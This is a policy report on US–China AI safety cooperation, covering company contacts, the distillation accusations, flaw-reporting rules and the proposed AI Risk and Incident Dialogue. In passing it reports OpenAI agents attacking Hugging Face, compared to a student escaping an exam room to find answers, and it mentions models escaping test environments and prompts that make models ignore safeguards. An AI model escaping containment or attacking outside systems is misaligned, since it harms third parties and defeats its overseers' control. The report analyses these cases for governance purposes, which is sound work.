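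Security contacts are easier to find at the largest companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all run security response centres that accept outside reports of software flaws. Their staff know how to handle a report of a stolen password or a broken login page, but may not know who in the company deals with a model that deceives its testers.

### Do the companies talk to each other?

American AI companies have direct contact with one another. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). American companies also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no Chinese company among them (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*).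 Members must show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale and have a proven commitment to safety. A Chinese developer without a published safety framework would find the second condition hard to meet, even if the American members wanted it to join.

Western and Chinese experts have mostly made contact indirectly. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. A mediation group with experience in conflict regions led the talks. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the governments knew about the talks.

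GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reports that in September 2024 the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined the American companies Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for large language models. They worked under a Geneva-based body called the World Digital Technology Academy. This is the clearest known case of direct contact on a safety question. But standards work is slow and public, so a company would be unlikely to use it to reveal that its newest model had escaped a test environment.

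Maxwell reports that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's questions. Private conversations that no company has disclosed surely take place, particularly between former colleagues. But an employee's friendship is a poor substitute for an agreed contact, because the company loses that connection when the employee leaves.

Commercial links may be stronger than safety links. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in an investigation with the House committee on China, found that some new Chinese licences require large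 commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. An American purchasing manager may therefore have a contact at a Chinese AI company that a safety researcher lacks.

### The dispute over copying

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the American and Chinese governments met in New York, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The alleged method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its use on a huge scale in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

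According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies have made millions of requests since at least late 2024, many through proxy services that hide where requests come from. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also judge that the Chinese government probably knew, but outsiders cannot check this.

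Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

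OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, after American officials accused Moonshot, Bessent warned of sanctions. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), thought that Chinese retaliation could wreck both the AI dialogue and the September summit, but both survived. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the governments agreed to continue their AI talks despite the accusations. Concordia AI visited OpenAI the following month.

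The effect on companies is harder to see. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July, just as Washington was accusing Moonshot. But the big Chinese companies had also stayed away from Geneva in 2023, long before the dispute, so the dispute cannot be the only reason for their caution. Laboratories had very little safety contact to begin with, which is the main reason the advisory is not known to have ended any.

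The dispute over copying has probably made new contact less likely. An American researcher who writes to Moonshot is now contacting a company that the US government accuses of theft, and the employer's lawyers will want to know why. A Chinese engineer has reason to be careful too, because explaining how a model acquired a dangerous habit may reveal what the company trained it on. The Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious group to invite Chinese developers to, but it has taken on a role against them. In April 2026, three of its members began sharing ways to detect Chinese copying, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post about the group.

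The agencies recommend that American companies subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers, which could also interfere with safety testing. A Chinese laboratory that tests an American model for dangerous knowledge could look like a copier, because it also sends thousands of unusual prompts and may need a proxy to get around American companies' restrictions on access from China. It might then receive altered answers and publish a wrong conclusion about the model's safety. A company could avoid this by registering a few Chinese testers and giving them monitored accounts, but it would first need to know and trust them.

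### Whom to tell about a software flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a product normally tells its maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. Chinese law complicates this because, since 1 September 2021, a company that provides software or network equipment in China has had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The ministry shares the report with the police and the computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC. Few companies can fix a serious flaw in two days, so the government often knows about it while users are still exposed.

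The government could use this knowledge to protect Chinese networks or to attack foreign ones. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that reports also reach part of the Ministry of State Security, which Western governments accuse of hacking. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had helped Chinese hackers use more unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because hackers can also find or buy flaws in other ways. The European Union also requires companies to report flaws quickly to public authorities, but only if attackers are already exploiting them or they have caused a serious incident.

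The rules also affect Chinese researchers, who may report an unpublished flaw abroad only to the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business made such a report to the American foundation behind Log4j, a free component in a vast number of programs. The engineer warned that attackers could use the flaw to take over computers. The industry ministry learned of it from others about two weeks later. It then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Chinese employers have probably concluded that they should tell the ministry no later than they tell the foreign maker.

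A foreign researcher's choice depends mainly on whose product has the flaw.

| Where the flaw is | Whom to tell first | When the Chinese government may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese product | Its maker | Within two days of the maker |
| A Western product | Its maker | At publication, or earlier if the maker has a Chinese subsidiary that the rules cover |
| A free component used in both countries | The people who maintain it | Within two days of a Chinese company that uses it |
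| The safeguards of a Chinese AI model | Its developer | Unclear, but possibly within two days |

Keeping quiet about a flaw in a Chinese product is usually worse than reporting it, since only the maker can fix it and someone else may find it. The researcher can reduce the risk by sending a proposed fix with the report, which shortens the time between report and repair. It also helps to work out beforehand how users could protect themselves, for instance by switching off one feature, and to warn the most exposed users on the day of the report.

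The last row is uncertain because a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards may or may not count as a flaw in a network product. A cautious company would probably report it, so a researcher should leave out anything the developer doesn't need, such as the full text of a dangerous answer.

The developer of an open model often doesn't know who has downloaded it, so warning users is difficult. The House committees found that American companies use Chinese models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Maxwell, citing Reuters, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose this use. The purpose would be to reduce American reliance on Chinese AI, but disclosure would also give a researcher with an urgent warning a list of companies to call.

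## Would more dialogue reduce the risks?

More dialogue would probably reduce the risks that neither government wants to run, such as accidents, misread signals and attacks by criminals. It would do little about the risks of the race to develop the technology, because neither government has offered to slow down. Sceptics doubt that dialogue would reduce even the shared risks. They argue that talks leak knowledge, give a rival time to catch up, reward China for walking out, produce promises nobody can check and involve people who have no power to act.

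### Do talks give knowledge away?

In June 2023 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, led a group of lawmakers in urging the State Department not to renew the Science and Technology Agreement. They expected China to use joint projects to strengthen its military. Joint work on AI safety raises the same worry, because making a model safer can also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them more useful in general.

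Some former US officials reply that Washington learns from talks too. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July that talks show Washington where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and what has succeeded or failed (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

This is a good argument for talking, but it is awkward to make in public. Chu added that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who reads that has a reason to say less at the next meeting. How much Washington can learn also depends on who attends. Diplomats and professors know little about unreleased models, and American officials are unlikely to publish what they learn from anyone who knows more.

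### Do talks buy time, or concessions?

Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued more broadly in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that Biden's attempt to manage competition with China put process ahead of results and bred complacency. Reuters had provided some evidence for this in May 2023, when it reported that the State Department had held back export controls and human rights sanctions after the balloon incident to limit the damage to relations. An American government that hoped for an AI agreement might delay chip controls in the same way while Chinese laboratories caught up.

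The United States and China each think delay would help the other, so at least one of them must be wrong. To Beijing, a pause looks like a way for the United States to keep its lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development and said it would need China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had shaped, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

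So far the talks have not visibly delayed anything. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls, policy on open-source models or access to American models. This mostly answers the objection about delay, but it also removes the subjects that interest China most.

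The objection about concessions has better evidence. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China stopped cooperating with the United States to fight illegal drugs. It agreed to resume when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. That same week, the United States took a Chinese police forensic institute off the Entity List, where it had been since 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. A sceptic can fairly say that China won a concession for resuming cooperation it had stopped.

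Even supporters of an AI channel expect this problem. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly the same danger, because neither will then hold up a channel it also wants. In the drugs case, the Americans needed Chinese help far more than China needed theirs. With AI incidents the need is more even, since a runaway agent could start in either country and do damage in the other. China also does not always get a concession in return for talking. It resumed talks between defence ministers after replacing its sanctioned minister, and the United States did not lift the sanctions.

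### Promises nobody can check, from people who cannot act

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals often prefer no arms agreement because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspector where the other side is weak. Compliance is even harder to check with AI, because outsiders can rarely tell what is being trained in a data centre. Bessent's reported understanding on human involvement in military decisions would be just as hard to check.

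One reply is to invest in better ways of checking compliance. A paper by the research organisation RAND, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends that the United States build technology to verify possible agreements so that it keeps the option of making them. RAND's stated aim is to secure an American advantage as well as human survival, so supporting the proposal does not require trusting Beijing. But methods for checking how much computing power someone has used are still at an early stage, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

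For now the sceptics are right about limits on development, but much less so about warnings. If China reports that an AI agent is attacking American servers from a certain address, American engineers can soon check the report by looking at the servers.

The complaint that talks reach people without power is partly about who is sent and partly about what they do when they meet. Asia Society's expertise-authority gap explains the problem with who is sent. Kimmel, who supports talks, adds that earlier efforts turned into energetic exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* defends the talks on the grounds that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped to prepare the 2024 government meeting in Geneva. But that shows only that one meeting led to another, and the Geneva meeting achieved little.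 The involvement of Bessent and He Lifeng is a better answer to the charge of powerlessness, though not to the lack of expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to send senior officials together with real technical experts, which either government could do at the next session without the other's consent.

### Do the two sides fear the same things?

If shared fear protects a channel from bargaining, it matters whether both sides feel it. The alarm in Chinese official texts has grown noticeably since 2025. That year, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh. They add that Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and has recently singled out loss of control.

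In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, replaced version 2.0 of China's AI safety framework. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of the internet regulator, describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. Its preface calls for vigilance about whether AI will develop beyond people's ability to predict and control it. One of its five principles is about preventing loss of control, and a new appendix covers the risks of AI agents. But the top priority of Chinese policy has not changed, since the framework calls innovation and development the "first task".

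The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July prompted a more pointed response in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong compares the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. He or she cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will escape control completely, concludes that the danger is real, and blames the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

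*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay under the byline Qing Yuan. The author sees signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints, and writes that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. According to Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Thibodeau cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and notes that it does not call for slowing down.

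Qing spends most of the essay on other subjects, complaining that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models and that unnamed countries have split the AI industry with repeated export controls. Qing says the resulting distrust blocks cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment, and proposes building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This is nearly the reverse of Bessent's agenda, which starts with runaway agents and criminals.

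One passage in the essay is more promising for the incident channel. Qing writes that in 2026 a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that conflicting national rules on reporting flaws delayed the response. A line to Washington could help with this kind of problem, though Qing doesn't propose one as the answer.

American officials' fears are no more uniform. Thibodeau reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails". But the American delegate at the UN's AI dialogue in July spoke mainly about adoption and growth. Warnings of human extinction come mostly from researchers and executives at American companies. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable, and one could say much the same of the Trump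 administration. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts how three American researchers went to China in late April 2026 to argue that loss of control was a serious danger. Making the same argument in Washington might have been equally useful.

Chinese companies also differ from their government. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, according to Thibodeau, while the government's new framework treats self-improvement as something to watch closely.

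The two sides therefore share fairly little ground, though enough to exchange warnings, if not to agree on a pause. CISS suggests organising the official talks around three kinds of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Officials in both capitals now worry publicly about the first two. Their concerns hardly overlap on systemic risks, where China's main complaint is that poorer countries are falling behind.

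### What the documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground more systematically in 2025. They collected 44 government and company documents on AI, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labelled the documents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, recording which risks each one raised and which governance methods it favoured. They counted a topic as an overlap if it appeared often in both countries' documents, and graded each overlap as strong or moderate.

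The two countries' documents shared concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. Documents from both countries also included the views that many groups should have a say in governing AI and that AI can itself improve safety. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that diplomats start with such subjects.

These subjects are rather mild, and the method could hardly show whether the two sides mean the same thing by them. For example, a Chinese rule on transparency may require a company to register its algorithm with the regulator, while an American company may promise only to tell users more about its product. The glossary work at Brookings and Tsinghua suggests that such differences are common. The collection also dates from April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and before the strongest Chinese warnings appeared.

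More recent rules seem to converge on more serious risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), cites incident reporting as an example. A California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including stolen models and loss of control. New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reports of serious incidents. These requirements matter for dialogue because a government can only pass on what its companies have told it. But the American examples are state laws, so the reports do not go first to the federal officials who would contact Beijing.

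### Which safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues approached the question from the side of possible harm. They asked four things about any joint work on technical AI safety:

- Could it make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways?
- Could it help the rival's AI more than one's own?
- Could it reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
- Could it give the rival a chance to sabotage or misuse something?

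They then rated four areas of research and judged the first two in the table to be easier for rivals than the last two, but they did not put all four in strict order.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Other secrets revealed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
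| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluating models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable subject because they record what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model. The main danger is political: governments and companies often use standards to favour their own products, so even a harmless subject can produce a one-sided text.

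Verification mostly confirms a claim that both sides already know, such as how much computing power a developer used, so it need not reveal anything new about the model. But an inspector in a data centre would see its security systems, and a rival who helped to design the checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

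Infrastructure means shared computers or software for safety research. People can use powerful computers for almost anything, including building the models that the research is meant to guard against. Simple testing software carries less risk, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes some.

Evaluation is risky to discuss because testers try to draw out everything a model can do, and the methods they use can also improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the same instruction into some products. The laboratory that is behind gains most from learning such methods.

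The ratings are the judgements of 22 authors. Several of them organise or attend dialogues with Chinese scientists, and none lists a Chinese institution, so a Chinese team might well rate the dangers differently. The ratings also leave out the benefits. The lowest-risk work isn't always the most useful, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent wants falls partly in the riskier half of the table.

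### A safe topic and an unsafe one

A common form for reporting AI incidents is an example of a safe topic. It might record what the system did, when it started, which networks it reached and whether it is still running. This information would not help anyone build a better model, so the form passes the first two tests. It passes the third if the two sides leave out details such as the layout of the affected network, and the fourth because neither side gets access to the other's systems. The remaining danger is that a country could define "incident" to include the other's failures but not its own.

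By contrast, a joint test of whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon would require the testers to share their best methods for getting full answers from it, and those methods could also make other models more capable. The side with the weaker methods would gain more. Specialists in biological weapons would have to write the questions and mark the answers, and the marked answers would be among the most sensitive parts of the project. People from a rival country would also have access to the model and could look for ways to copy it or get around its safeguards.

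The two governments could still discuss biological misuse. They could agree that developers should test for it before release, compare how they keep test data secure, or tell each other when a published model has failed a test. The danger comes from sharing the test questions, the answers and access, so negotiators can often discuss an unsafe topic safely by asking for less detail.

### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

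Godek and Elmgren have proposed a permanent body for this kind of work, the US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID). Officials from both countries would agree on definitions and categories of risk, regularly exchange information on incidents and domestic rules, set up a procedure for notifying each other of incidents, and meet after an incident to review what happened.

Each side would appoint a representative to lead the coordinating group, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly meeting of senior officials during the Obama administration. Cybersecurity specialists would join the technical officials and industry representatives in the subgroups. Defence channels would be adapted to deal with military AI in the physical world. Godek and Elmgren want regular meetings and a phased start.

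The plan's appointed leaders, working groups and narrow subject come from the maritime agreement of 1998, and its review after an incident resembles the special meeting on Guam in 2001. The engineers who test and monitor models would be the nearest equivalent to the agreement's seagoing officers. A leading laboratory can release several models in a year, so the AI subgroups would have to meet more often than the maritime groups, which meet yearly.

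AIRID deals fairly well with the fear of leaks. Definitions and notification procedures fall within the safest of the four research areas. Regular exchanges of information need more care, because a conversation about a new risk can easily turn to how someone discovered it. AIRID also would not give either side much more time, since it would not stop anyone from building a model.

It does less to address concessions and suspensions. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, and a fixed schedule of meetings gives either government something to cancel. Elmgren and Koh would reduce this danger by having civilian agencies run an incident channel. They suggest the State Department and CAISI for the United States, perhaps with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for China. The civilian parts of AIRID could then continue while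 the military parts were suspended, provided the founding text kept them separate.

A separate channel would also, in principle, be faster than the defence telephone link, which requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. But participation in their channel would be voluntary, so, as with existing channels, nobody would have to answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for forming a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular use is probably the best remedy, because a duty officer who exchanged a routine message last week is more likely to recognise an urgent one.

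The review meetings are the most valuable part of the plan for verification. In the Track 2 exercise about Green-Land and Blue-Land, nobody believed an apology for a faulty weapon without evidence of how its owner had tested it. At a review meeting, each side could ask for that evidence while the incident was still fresh enough to give both a reason to provide it. Either side could refuse, but the other would learn something from the refusal.

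The two best-known incidents of 2026 suggest that the notification procedure alone would not be enough. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Under that definition, a duty officer could reasonably have sent no message about either the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship or the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese officials would still have wanted to know what the Americans had changed afterwards. The two sides would discuss this in AIRID's regular exchanges and reviews, which could happen weeks later and would not depend on anyone answering a telephone.
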